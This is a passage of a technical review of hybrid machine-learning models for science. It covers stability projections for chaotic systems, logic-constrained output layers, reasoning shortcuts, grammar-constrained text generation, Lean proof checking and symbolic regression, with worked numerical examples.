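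Modellers usually aim for the right long-term statistics instead, such as how often each state occurs. In *Learning Chaos In A Linear Way*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2025) argue that these statistics are far more valuable than short-term accuracy for chaotic systems. The statistics exist because many of these systems are dissipative, meaning that every trajectory ends up in a bounded region, where it keeps returning to a complicated set of states called the strange attractor.

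A learned model may reproduce how small differences between nearby states grow, but not the forces that keep the motion bounded. During a long simulation, it may reach a state outside the training data, and its predictions can then grow without limit.

Tang, Sapsis and Azizan (2024), in *Learning Chaotic Dynamics with Embedded Dissipativity*, developed a layer that keeps predicted motion within a bounded region. Earlier methods with a similar guarantee often required the modeller to specify the region or other details in advance, whereas this method learns the region from the same data as the motion. It was published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, as Chandler reports in *New approach enables physically consistent AI models of chaotic systems*.

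### The stability projection

The model has three learned parts. The first is an ordinary network f̂(x), which predicts the rate of change at state x. The second is an energy-like function

V(x) = (x − x₀)ᵀ Q (x − x₀)

where training chooses the centre x₀ and the matrix Q. V is zero at the centre and grows in every direction, but it needn't correspond to any physical energy. The third part is a positive number c. The states with V(x) ≤ c form an ellipsoid, called a level set, and the aim is to draw all motion into it.

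The layer requires the following condition at every state:

dV/dt + V − c ≤ 0

Outside the ellipsoid, V is greater than c, so V must fall. Inside, V may rise, but more and more slowly as the state approaches the boundary. The motion can therefore be chaotic inside the ellipsoid but can't leave it. If V starts above c, the excess V − c shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t).

By the chain rule, dV/dt is the gradient of V multiplied by the rate of change, ∇V · f. The condition is therefore a single linear inequality on f, and the projection formula given earlier for such inequalities applies:

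f\* = f̂ − ∇V · max(0, ∇V · f̂ + V − c) / ‖∇V‖²

For example, let V = x² + y² and c = 4, so the level set is a disc of radius 2. At the point (3, 0), V is 9 and its gradient is (6, 0). Suppose the network predicts a rate of change of (1, 2), which would make V rise at a rate of 6. The violation is 6 + (9 − 4) = 11, so the layer subtracts (6, 0) × 11/36 and returns (−0.83, 2). V now falls at a rate of 5, equal to its excess over c, and the sideways part of the motion is still 2.

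The theorem applies to a smooth V that is bounded below and grows without limit in every direction. If the condition holds at every state, the level set attracts every trajectory, and no trajectory can leave it once inside. The formula enforces the condition for any network output, so every trajectory of the corrected model stays bounded.

The theorem assumes continuous time, but the experiments used steps of 0.01, and finite steps can break the guarantee. If the network in the example had predicted a sideways rate of 20 instead of 2, a single Euler step of 0.1 would move the state to (2.92, 2) and raise V from 9 to 12.5.

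If an ellipsoid attracts all motion, larger ellipsoids with the same shape do too, so prediction error alone does not determine the level set. Tang and colleagues therefore add the ellipsoid's volume to the training loss, which favours the smallest ellipsoid that still allows a good fit.

They tested the method on three standard chaotic systems. Lorenz 63 is a three-variable model of convection, and Lorenz 96 is a simplified model of the atmosphere, here with five variables. The third is an eight-variable version of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes phenomena such as unstable flame fronts. For the last two, the training data was four trajectories of 500 steps. They then ran each model 25 times for 50,000 steps and compared its Fourier spectrum with that of the true system. The spectrum shows how much of the motion occurs at each frequency.

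| System | Ordinary network: runs that blew up | Ordinary network: spectrum error (%) | Corrected network: spectrum error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz 63 | 0 of 25 | 0.00064 | 0.00074 |
| Lorenz 96 | 24 of 25 | Not computable | 0.0020 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, eight variables | 6 of 25 | Not computable | 0.0034 |

The layer made the biggest difference on Lorenz 96, where almost every run without it failed. On Lorenz 63, the ordinary network never blew up and was slightly more accurate than the network with the layer. Tang and colleagues suggest that Lorenz 63's stronger dissipation may have kept the ordinary network stable.

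In *Learning Deep Dissipative Dynamics*, Okamoto and Kojima derive another projection for learned dynamics. It enforces a broader kind of dissipativity, which also covers how a system responds to external inputs.

### Fields that vary in space

A fluid's state is a whole field of values, one at each point in space. Goertzen, Tang and Azizan (2025), in *ECO*, adapt the method to such systems by representing the field on a grid. Their network predicts the field at the next time step directly, without a rate of change or a solver. The condition becomes

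V(next) ≤ α · max(V(now), c)

where α is slightly less than 1. Outside the level set, V must fall by at least a fixed percentage at every step, and from inside, the next state must also be inside. With α = 0.99, which the researchers used, a field that starts with V at 100 times c enters the level set within about 460 steps, apart from a small allowance explained below. This guarantee applies to the steps that the model actually takes, so it avoids the gap between continuous time and finite steps.

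The condition limits the next state to an ellipsoid, and a formula moves any prediction outside it to a point on its surface. That point isn't generally the nearest one, so the earlier proof that projection can't increase the error does not apply. To keep the layer smooth enough for training, ECO blends the original and corrected predictions near the boundary. The blend can fall slightly outside the ellipsoid, but the researchers prove that, with their settings, all trajectories stay bounded if α is below 0.9913.

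ECO stayed bounded in a 2,000-step simulation of the full Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, with 512 grid points, and in a 10,000-step simulation of a two-dimensional turbulent flow that follows the Navier–Stokes equations, with 64 × 64 points. The same network without the layer blew up on the first and grew to unrealistically large values on the second.

They also compared how often different values occurred in the simulations and in the true systems, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if two distributions are identical. The divergence fell from 0.63 to 0.02 on the first system and from 0.14 to 0.06 on the second. In a stricter comparison, which took the two main patterns in each field together, it fell from 11.9 to 1.3 and from 5.3 to 1.0, so the simulations' statistics still differed noticeably from the true ones.

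### Bounded but wrong

The theorems guarantee only that the motion stays bounded. For example, the law dx/dt = −x satisfies Tang and colleagues' condition for every level set centred on zero, but all its motion dies away. A model that learned this law for a turbulent flow would never blow up, but its long-term statistics would be wrong. ECO's good statistics came from the network's fit to the data. The layer prevented runaway errors but did not guarantee that the statistics would be accurate.

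The level set may also be too large to be useful. The volume penalty discourages this, but its weight is a choice, and an ellipsoid only roughly fits an attractor with a complicated shape. ECO also restricts Q to a diagonal matrix to save computation. The level set then can't reflect that neighbouring points in a fluid tend to have similar values, so it may include many fields that never occur. Goertzen and colleagues suggest more flexible energy functions as future work.

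A level set that is too small does more harm, because the layer then overrides correct predictions. A dissipative system may lose energy more slowly than the condition requires. Suppose the true law is dx/dt = −0.1x, the network has learned it perfectly, and the level set is x² ≤ 4. At x = 10, the correct rate of change is −1, but the condition requires −4.8 or less, so the layer makes the state return at 4.8 times the correct rate.

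Both papers trained and tested their models with the same equations and physical settings, so the tests don't show what happens when conditions change. For example, a system might follow dx/dt = F − x, where F is an outside force that the network receives as an input. If F is 1.5 during training, the system settles at 1.5. A level set of x² ≤ 4 contains this state, and the layer leaves the true law unchanged. If F later rises to 3, the real system settles at 3. Even if the network has learned the law perfectly and predicts 3 − x at every state, the layer will hold the simulation at 2.

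## Logical rules, grammars and proof checkers

A layer that enforces a physical constraint can adjust a number by any amount needed. Labels and words have no in-between values, so a model that must satisfy a logical rule usually sets the probability of every forbidden answer to zero and rescales the rest.

### Giving forbidden answers zero probability

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, built an output layer that does this for any rule of propositional logic (statements joined by "and", "or" and "not"). For an input x and a combination of labels y, the layer computes

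p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is the probability before the rule applies, and c is 1 if the combination obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Z is the total of q · c over all combinations, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a network labels photographs as "cat", "dog" and "animal", and the rule is that every cat and every dog is an animal. For one photograph, the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8, "dog" 0.1 and "animal" 0.4. If it treats the labels as independent, the eight combinations have these probabilities:

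| Labels | Before the rule | Allowed? | After the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.108 | Yes | 0.21 |
| Animal | 0.072 | Yes | 0.14 |
| Cat | 0.432 | No | 0 |
| Cat, animal | 0.288 | Yes | 0.57 |
| Dog | 0.012 | No | 0 |
| Dog, animal | 0.008 | Yes | 0.02 |
| Cat, dog | 0.048 | No | 0 |
| Cat, dog, animal | 0.032 | Yes | 0.06 |

The probabilities of the allowed combinations add up to 0.508, so the layer divides each of them by 0.508. The most probable answer changes from "cat" alone, which breaks the rule, to "cat, animal".

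If the true combination obeys the rule, this step never lowers its probability, because Z is at most 1. Nearest-point projection has a similar property for convex constraints. But the answer can still be wrong. If the photograph shows a chair, the correct answer is no labels, and the layer still answers "cat, animal" even though the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.108 to 0.21. If the rule is false, as it is for a toy cat, the layer gives the correct answer zero probability.

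The number of combinations grows from eight for three labels to more than a thousand trillion for fifty, so Ahmed and colleagues compile the rule into a circuit, a graph of sums and products that reuses shared parts of the calculation. A second circuit represents q and can capture correlations between labels, unlike the independent probabilities above. Computing Z takes time at most proportional to the product of the two circuits' sizes.

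They tested the layer on finding the shortest route through a small grid with missing links and the route with the lowest total weight across a map from the game Warcraft II. They compared it with an ordinary network and one trained with the semantic loss, a penalty equal to −log Z.

| Task | Model | Valid routes (%) | Exactly right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Ordinary network | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Grid | Semantic loss | 75.2 | 28.5 |
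| Grid | Semantic probabilistic layer | 100 | 37.6 |
| Warcraft | Ordinary network | 56.9 | 55.0 |
| Warcraft | Semantic loss | 61.2 | 59.4 |
| Warcraft | Semantic probabilistic layer | 100 | 78.2 |

On the grid, more than 60% of the layer's routes were valid but wrong. On the Warcraft maps, the total weight of its wrong routes was nearly as low as that of the right ones, because of training rather than the rule. On an unfamiliar kind of map, the layer would still return a connected route, but its total weight could be far higher than necessary.

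### Fuzzy truth values

Logic Tensor Networks also turn rules into a training objective, but they use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. In a common version, "not a" has the value 1 − a, "a and b" has the value ab, and "a or b" has the value a + b − ab. Training adjusts the network to make the rules as true as possible.

In the photograph example, "if cat, then animal" means "not cat, or animal", which has the value 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.52. The rule for dogs has the value 0.94, and multiplying the two values gives 0.52 × 0.94 = 0.489 for both rules together. The probability that the labels obey both rules is 0.508. The fuzzy value differs from this probability because multiplying is correct only for independent statements, and both rules depend on the label "animal".

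Rewriting the two rules as one, "if cat or dog, then animal", gives a value of exactly 0.508. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) note that logically equivalent rules can have different fuzzy versions, so the wording of a rule can affect what the network learns. They also explain that Logic Tensor Networks use the rules when making predictions but can still give an inconsistent answer.

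Rocha and colleagues add that the truth values come from fitted networks. Those networks can return arbitrary values on unfamiliar inputs, and the fuzzy formulas then combine those values into a confident answer. Rounding the result to true or false doesn't help, because the boundary between the two is also fitted.

A network can also satisfy a rule without learning the concepts in it. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a model can satisfy "P implies Q" by always answering "not P". For example, a network that never reports a cat or a dog satisfies both rules about animals.

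### Exact logic with estimated facts

DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, divides the work differently. Networks estimate the probabilities of basic facts, and the logic computes the probability of each conclusion exactly from them. In a standard test, the program receives images of two handwritten digits and returns their sum:

p(sum = s) = Σ p(first digit = a) · p(second digit = b), over all pairs with a + b = s

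Suppose the images show a 1 and a 5. The network gives the first image a 90% chance of being a 1 and a 10% chance of being a 7. It gives the second an 80% chance of being a 5 and a 20% chance of being a 6. The sum then has a 72% chance of being 6, 18% of being 7, 8% of being 12 and 2% of being 13.

Now suppose the 1 is in unfamiliar handwriting, and the network gives a 90% chance that it is a 7. The most probable sum is then 12, again with probability 0.72. This answer is wrong even though the addition is still exact. Rocha and colleagues describe DeepProbLog's logic as exact relative to the probabilities it receives.

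The addition rule extends to longer numbers without retraining. If the network reads each digit correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it reads all 20 digits of two ten-digit numbers correctly 82% of the time. If unfamiliar handwriting lowers its accuracy to 80% per digit, the chance of reading all 20 correctly falls to about 1%.

### Right sums from wrong digits

The network in DeepProbLog usually trains only on the final answers, without labels for the individual digits. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) show in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that the network can then learn the wrong digits and still get the sums right, which they call a reasoning shortcut.

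*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives an example with two training sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. But given a 2 and a 4, it returns 7 instead of 6. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 ways of reading the four digits fit the training data, and only one of them is correct. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training data rules out the other 59. The first added sum fixes the reading of 5, which fixes the readings of 4 and 3, and the reading of 3 fixes that of 2.

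A network can learn to give the right sums while misreading the digits, even when its training data include every possible pair. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained models on all 100 pairs of digits and examined 30 runs of each method that had learned the sums almost perfectly. They found such shortcuts in 96.7% of the DeepProbLog runs, 82.9% of the semantic loss runs and all of the Logic Tensor Network runs. These networks saw both images at once, so they could, for example, read every pair that adds up to 9 as a 0 and a 9. The shortcuts disappeared when the researchers made the network read each image separately. Two images of a 5 must then get the same reading, and 5 is the only digit that gives 10 when added to itself.

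Reading each digit separately was not enough when the training data covered only 16 of the 100 pairs, eight with both digits even and eight with both odd. A network could then swap even and odd digits and still get the sum right, for example by reading 4 + 8 as 5 + 7. The researchers also tested DeepProbLog on real driving scenes, where it had to choose among four actions by recognising 21 concepts, such as obstacles and a clear road. The table gives F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error and run from 0 to 100.

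| Task | Model | Score for final answers | Score for digits or concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, 16 training pairs | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Sums, 16 training pairs | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Sums, 16 training pairs | Logic Tensor Network | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Driving | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving, concepts labelled | DeepProbLog | 68.2 | 60.5 |

A shortcut does little harm while the inputs and rules stay the same, but it can be dangerous when they change. Suppose a car must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights still stops correctly. If the same network controls an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, it will drive on during an emergency even when there are people in the road.

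One remedy is to train on several tasks that use the same concepts. If the network must predict both the sum and the product of two digits, a sum of 9 and a product of 20 can only come from a 4 and a 5. Other examples that share one of these digits then determine which image is the 4 and which is the 5. In a small test, DeepProbLog's score for recognising digits was 0.0 when it learned sums alone, 37.6 for products alone and 99.8 for both.

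A few labelled examples can also be enough. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) compares each new image with labelled examples, called prototypes. With one example per concept, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 4% to 96% on a digit task with even and odd numbers, and from 25% to 94% on a task with logical patterns. The paper's supporting theory assumes that the network's internal representations of different concepts form separate clusters, which may not hold for complicated scenes. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) also uses a single labelled example per concept. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, neither prototypes nor full concept labels removed all the shortcuts from the driving task.

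Modellers can look for possible shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the search as a logic puzzle. If two concepts, such as the digits 1 and 2, can swap places without breaking any constraint, the network can't learn from the final answers which is which.

### Grammars for generated text

Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a grammar-constrained generator checks which tokens could still lead to a valid text, sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the probabilities of the allowed ones. If the text ends before hitting a length limit, its syntax is guaranteed to be valid, however unusual the request.

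A grammar constrains the form of an output but not its meaning. A grammar for weather records can require a number after the word "temperature", but it accepts 40 degrees even if the correct value is 14. Similarly, a program can follow every rule of its language and still delete the wrong file.

Token-by-token masking can also make the text less accurate, because it removes invalid tokens without considering how likely each remaining token is to lead to a valid ending. Suppose a form asks for the length of a room in whole metres, and the room is 3.9 metres long. Without the grammar, the model starts with "3" 90% of the time and "4" 10% of the time. After "3", it almost always adds a decimal point and stops only 1% of the time. After "4", it stops 90% of the time.

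The model's probability of writing exactly "3" is therefore 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and its probability of writing exactly "4" is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Among valid answers, "4" is ten times as likely as "3". But both digits are valid first tokens, so the mask leaves their probabilities at 90% and 10%. The mask then blocks the decimal point, so the model enters "3" in the form nine times out of ten.

The semantic probabilistic layer avoids this distortion because it rescales the probabilities of complete answers. A text generator can do the same by writing complete answers without the mask and discarding the invalid ones, but in this example it would discard about 90% of them. It could also weight each token by the probability that a valid ending follows. Long texts have too many possible endings to sum their probabilities, so in practice this weight has to be estimated.

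### Learned provers and exact checkers

A proof checker can establish much more about a text than a grammar can. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs that a computer can check. In *Lean*, Subramanian (2026) describes the language's kernel, a small trusted program that checks proofs from untrusted sources. A language model can therefore search for a proof by any method, including guessing. If the kernel accepts the result, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, even if the problem is unlike anything in the model's training data. A weak model may find no proof, but the kernel will reject any invalid proof it submits.

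This assumes that someone runs the check and that the checker works. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean has 13 million lines. The mathematician who writes the Lean blog Xena ran out of memory trying to check it, and succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory (*…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). The security company Trail of Bits found a bug that let Lean accept a short, bogus proof of the same theorem. According to its post *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed it.

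Even a perfect checker can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The author would notice this mistake because no proof could pass. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is harder to notice. If the author accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no numbers would qualify, and a trivial proof would pass.

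In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its models, about 45% of them with Lean code. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported a few days later that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

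In November, Xena reported that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For example, one paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. The code is strong evidence for that corollary, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume it covered the whole conjecture.

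Sometimes a model writes the formal statement as well as the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that Axiom's AxiomProver translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then proves it, while a separate checker verifies each step of the proof. The checker does not verify the translation, so a person still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

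How hard that is depends on the theorem. One of OpenAI's results limits where the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, can equal zero. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard Lean library's definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for error or trickery. In Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

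## Replacing the learned part with a recovered formula

A modeller can use the neural network in a hybrid model only to find a formula for the term missing from the known equations. The network learns the term from data, and a search program then looks for a short formula that reproduces the network's output. The modeller replaces the network with this formula, so the finished model contains only equations.

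The replacement matters most outside the training data. At 6 metres per second, the pendulum's ReLU correction continues in a straight line and gives a drag of 2.0. If the search returns 0.1v², the model predicts the correct value, 3.6. The formula comes from the same data as the network, with the added assumption that the true law is short and built from familiar parts.

### Two ways to search

Sparse regression starts from a library of candidate terms φ₁, φ₂ and so on, such as v, v² and sin v. The modeller runs the trained network N at many states and looks for coefficients that minimize

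average of (N − w₁φ₁ − w₂φ₂ − …)² + μ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The last part is the same sparsity penalty as before. A common alternative is to fit all the coefficients without the penalty, drop the terms with small coefficients and refit the rest, repeating until no more terms are dropped. Both approaches assume that the missing term is a weighted sum of a few library entries. If the library has sin v but the true term is sin 2v, adjusting the coefficients won't recover it.

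Symbolic regression builds its own terms by combining operators the modeller supplies, such as addition, multiplication and the exponential, into formulas. It usually imitates evolution, starting with many random formulas, keeping the better ones, and altering or recombining them. The most complicated formula often has the lowest error but may be fitting noise, so PySR, a widely used program, scores formulas on both accuracy and simplicity. *Data-driven discovery of dynamical models in biology* (2025) notes that symbolic regression needs fewer prior assumptions than sparse regression. The method still assumes that the chosen operators can express the true law in a short formula.

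Either search could run directly on the measurements, but it would need rates of change, which are hard to get from noisy or sparse data. A trained network supplies these rates at any state. Ioannou, Liò and Cicuta (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems*, tried both on data simulated from a three-equation model of bacterial growth, with 5% noise. Symbolic regression recovered one equation from the noisy data and two from the output of a network trained on noisy data. In a hybrid, though, the search can recover the right term only if the network hasn't also relearned part of the known equation.

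### Predators and prey

Rackauckas, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning*, introduced the name "universal differential equation" and demonstrated the replacement on a simulated population of x prey and y predators:

dx/dt = 1.3x − 0.9xy

dy/dt = 0.8xy − 1.8y

The xy terms describe predators eating prey. The researchers built into the hybrid the prey's birth rate and the rule that predators die in proportion to their number. Networks had to learn the xy terms from 61 measurements of the prey and only 6 of the predators, with 1% noise.

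Sparse regression on the trained networks left only quadratic terms, and a second regression gave coefficients of 0.9239 and 0.8145 for xy. These are 2.7% and 1.8% too high. Because the form is right, the percentage error in each term is the same at any population size.

Rackauckas and colleagues also tried sparse regression without the hybrid. They filled the gaps between the six predator measurements in four different ways and applied the regression to each result, but none gave the true equation. One of the four formulas for predator growth, −0.77y³ + 0.23y⁴ − 0.02y⁵, does not depend on the prey.

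The hybrid route was also unreliable. The researchers repeated the training 500 times, with 31 measurements of each population and noise from 0.1% to 5%. Without trying to tune the method, they recovered the missing terms in only about half of the runs. In most of the failed examples they plot, the fit looks good by eye, so a good fit is weak evidence that the formula is right.

### The same model before and after

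*Learning Governing Equations of Unobserved States in Dynamical Systems* (Grigorian, George and Arridge, 2024) compares extrapolation by a hybrid model with extrapolation after a formula replaces the hybrid's network. The first system was a simulated food chain of three species. The hybrid had the exact equations for the first and third species, and its network had to learn the law for the middle species, y, without any measurements of y. Training covered times 0 to 2, less than half of one population cycle.

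The hybrid was very accurate in that period but extrapolated poorly to time 20, even though two of its three equations were exact. Symbolic regression then turned the learned part into

dy/dt = −1.0004y + xy − yz

where the only error is that the first coefficient should be −1. With this formula in place of the network, the model followed the true populations closely up to time 20.

The short training period made the contrast larger, since the hybrid itself extrapolated better when trained on longer periods. Grigorian and colleagues chose a short period because a network can approximate the missing law more closely over it, which helps the search for a formula.

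Their second system was a chaotic five-variable version of the Lorenz equations, with two of the equations missing. The hybrid's extrapolation was unstable. The version with recovered formulas was accurate until about time 5, twenty times the length of the training period. With 0.3% noise in the data, the search still found formulas of the right form, but one coefficient was 35.026 instead of 35 and another was 9.986 instead of 10. Those small errors shortened the accurate forecast to about time 3.5.

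To get these results from noisy data, the researchers trained ten networks and searched for a formula that matched their average output. When they fitted a formula to each network separately, noise often introduced incorrect extra terms. On the food chain, the method generally failed at 10% noise even with averaging.

A formula extracted from a network can extrapolate better than the network itself, even when it fits the training data less well. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020) describes a formula extracted from a network that predicted the density of dark matter halos and was trained without the densest 20%. The network's error rose from 0.063 on the training data to 0.142 on the densest halos, while the formula's rose from 0.081 to 0.089.

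### Ten formulas for one missing term

A search usually returns one preferred formula, although others may fit almost as well. *Bayesian Inference for Missing Physics* (Strouwen, 2026) instead draws a sample of plausible formulas. Each formula has a prior probability, which is lower for more complicated formulas, and a likelihood, which measures how closely it matches the trained network's output. The program randomly changes a formula, for example by swapping an operator or deleting a branch. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule that, over a long run, makes formulas appear in proportion to their posterior probability, which combines the prior and the likelihood.

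Strouwen applied this to the same predator-prey equations and published ten draws for each missing term. The table gives the values of the draws for the predators' term, 0.8xy, at two points. One is the balance point around which the populations cycle, with 2.25 prey and 1.44 predators, and the other has 10 of each.

| Formula | Draws | At the balance point | At 10 prey and 10 predators |
|---|---|---|---|
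| 0.8xy (the truth) | | 2.6 | 80 |
| xy | 6 | 3.2 | 100 |
| (0.91y − 0.13)x | 1 | 2.7 | 90 |
| xy − 1/x | 1 | 2.8 | 100 |
| 0.79xy + 0.26 | 1 | 2.8 | 79 |
| 0.367xy² + 0.80 | 1 | 2.5 | 368 |

At the balance point, the formulas' highest prediction is about 1.3 times the lowest. With 10 of each species, it is more than 4 times the lowest, and the least accurate formula is one of the two that were most accurate at the balance point. For the prey's missing term, −0.9xy, one draw gave −1.16x − 1.25y + 1.5, which is within 0.01 of the truth at the balance point but gives −22.6 instead of −90 with 10 of each species.

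Formulas that look different can still make similar predictions outside the training data. On one test problem in *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* (2025), three search methods returned a sum of two hyperbolic tangents, 2 minus two fractions, and the constant 2. The first two formulas approach 2 as the inputs grow.

Disagreement among the draws is a useful warning, but they can all agree and still be wrong. They all use the same operators, and Strouwen's likelihood compares them with the network instead of the measurements, so they can share the network's errors.

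Better data can narrow the choice of formula. Strouwen also ran the method on a bioreactor whose true growth rate rises with the nutrient concentration and then levels off. Nearly all of the ten best formulas had this shape when the feeding schedule was designed to reveal the growth law, but with a random schedule none of the ten did, and they differed widely from one another.

A search for a formula can miss part of a law when that part has little visible effect in the data. Ioannou and colleagues' bacterial model contains the ratio ψ/(ψ + k), where ψ is a changing quantity in the cell and k is a constant. In their data, ψ averaged eight times k, so the ratio stayed near 0.9, and a search using only the three basic variables missed it. Yet the ratio would drop to 0.5 if ψ fell to k. In another of their searches, the program dropped a term that averaged 0.045 and lowered a constant from 2.079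 to 2.006 to compensate, which works only while the dropped term stays small.

### Rules for numbers of any size

Logical rules can also replace the learned part. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, developed differentiable inductive logic programming, which uses gradient descent to find rules and then extracts them as an ordinary logic program. In one test, the system had to learn which whole numbers are divisible by 3 from training data that covered only 0 to 6. The data specified which number was zero, which number followed which, and whether each number was divisible by 3.

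The program generates all the rules that fit a template and gives a weight to each possible pair of rules. It converts the weights into probabilities, applies the rules in proportion to them, and adjusts the weights until the conclusions match the labels. It then keeps only the rules whose probability is above a threshold. Under one solution, 0 belongs to the set, and any other number belongs if the number three below it does. The program had to construct "three below" from the relation "follows".

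Starting from 0, these rules reach every larger multiple of 3 and no other number. Evans and Grefenstette tested only 7, 8 and 9, but anyone who reads the rules can verify that they work for numbers of any size. Evans and Grefenstette contrast this with an ordinary network that another programmer had trained on a similar task with the numbers 100 to 1024, and that failed on numbers below 100.

The rules generalize because the rule language doesn't allow them to mention particular numbers, apart from the supplied fact about zero. This excludes a list such as "0, 3 and 6 only", which fits the training data equally well. If that list were correct, the learned rules would be wrong about 9 and every later multiple of 3.

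Older programs of this kind fail if even one training label is wrong, but the differentiable version tolerates some wrong labels. With 10% of the labels wrong, its mean squared error was at most 0.065 on each of six tasks.

### What the search can miss

Even with seven numbers, only 10% of 200 random starts found the rules for divisibility by 3. Evans and Grefenstette suggest running the program about 100 times and keeping the result with the lowest training error. If the runs are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. But the method needs so much memory that they tested it only on small problems, with rules about single objects or pairs.

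The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, and finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Rocha and colleagues cite benchmark comparisons in which formula-search programs missed a substantial fraction of the known equations. When they removed the sine operator from a search for a wave-shaped function, the program returned a wrong formula and gave no warning.

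A reasonable library can lack the right term. Drag reverses when the pendulum's velocity v does, so a modeller might include only odd powers, v and v³. The true law, 0.1v² with a sign that opposes the motion, is not a sum of these. The best fit to evenly spread speeds up to 2 metres per second gives a drag of

0.0625v + 0.0365v³

which is within 0.02 of the truth throughout the training range. At speed 6 it gives about 8.3 instead of 3.6. That error is nearly three times as large as the one from the ReLU network's straight line.

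The wrong formula gives an equally definite answer at every speed. Rocha and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that such a mistake can at least be inspected. An engineer who sees the v³ term can work out what it implies at higher speeds and take a measurement there. At speed 4, for example, the formula predicts a drag of 2.6, but the measured drag would be 1.6.

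## Tracing which outputs a guarantee covers

Most hybrid models keep their networks instead of replacing them with formulas, and many contain several fitted parts, so a guarantee may cover one of a model's outputs but not another. Under a rule that Rocha and colleagues propose, an output shares the weaknesses of all the fitted parts on its inference path, and only those. The inference path is the chain of computations that produces the output when the model runs. For example, a network that only guides a search for a formula is off the path because it takes no part in the predictions, though it affects which formula the search finds.

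The rule explains why the inverse-square model with built-in rotational symmetry stayed accurate at new angles but not at new distances. The model discards the angle before its network runs, so only the distance reaches a fitted part.

Read literally, though, the rule excludes some guarantees that do hold. In the bioreactor, the learned growth rate is used to compute both concentrations, and therefore their weighted total, but it can't change the equation for that total because the growth terms cancel. A Hamiltonian network's energy is also learned, yet it stays constant over time whatever the network's weights.

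A better procedure is to pick an output quantity, list every fitted part used to compute it, and imagine replacing each of those parts with an arbitrary function. The model guarantees only the properties that hold for every choice of these functions.

### A pendulum seen by a camera

Suppose a model predicts how fast a pendulum will pass the bottom of its swing, starting from a photograph taken at the moment of release. It has four stages:

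1. A network, the reader, estimates the release angle from the photograph.
2. A solver swings the weight down using the known gravity term.
3. During the swing, a second network supplies the drag.
4. A projection lowers the predicted speed if the energy at the bottom exceeds the energy at the estimated release angle.

| Quantity | Fitted parts on its path | What holds for any outputs of those parts |
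|---|---|---|
| Pull of gravity, given the estimated angle | None | It follows the sine law |
| Pull of gravity on the real weight | Reader | It is at most 9.8 |
| Predicted energy at the bottom | Reader, drag network | It is no more than the energy at the estimated angle |
| Predicted speed at the bottom | Reader, drag network | It is at most 6.26, the limit for a release from straight up |

The energy limit is only as accurate as the starting angle that the reader returns. If the weight starts at 90 degrees and the reader returns 70, the projection limits the speed to 3.59 metres per second, although the true speed is 4.01. If the reader returns 110, the limit rises to 5.13, and an impossible prediction of 4.6 passes unchanged. A learned calibration step placed after the projection can also push the speed above the limit.

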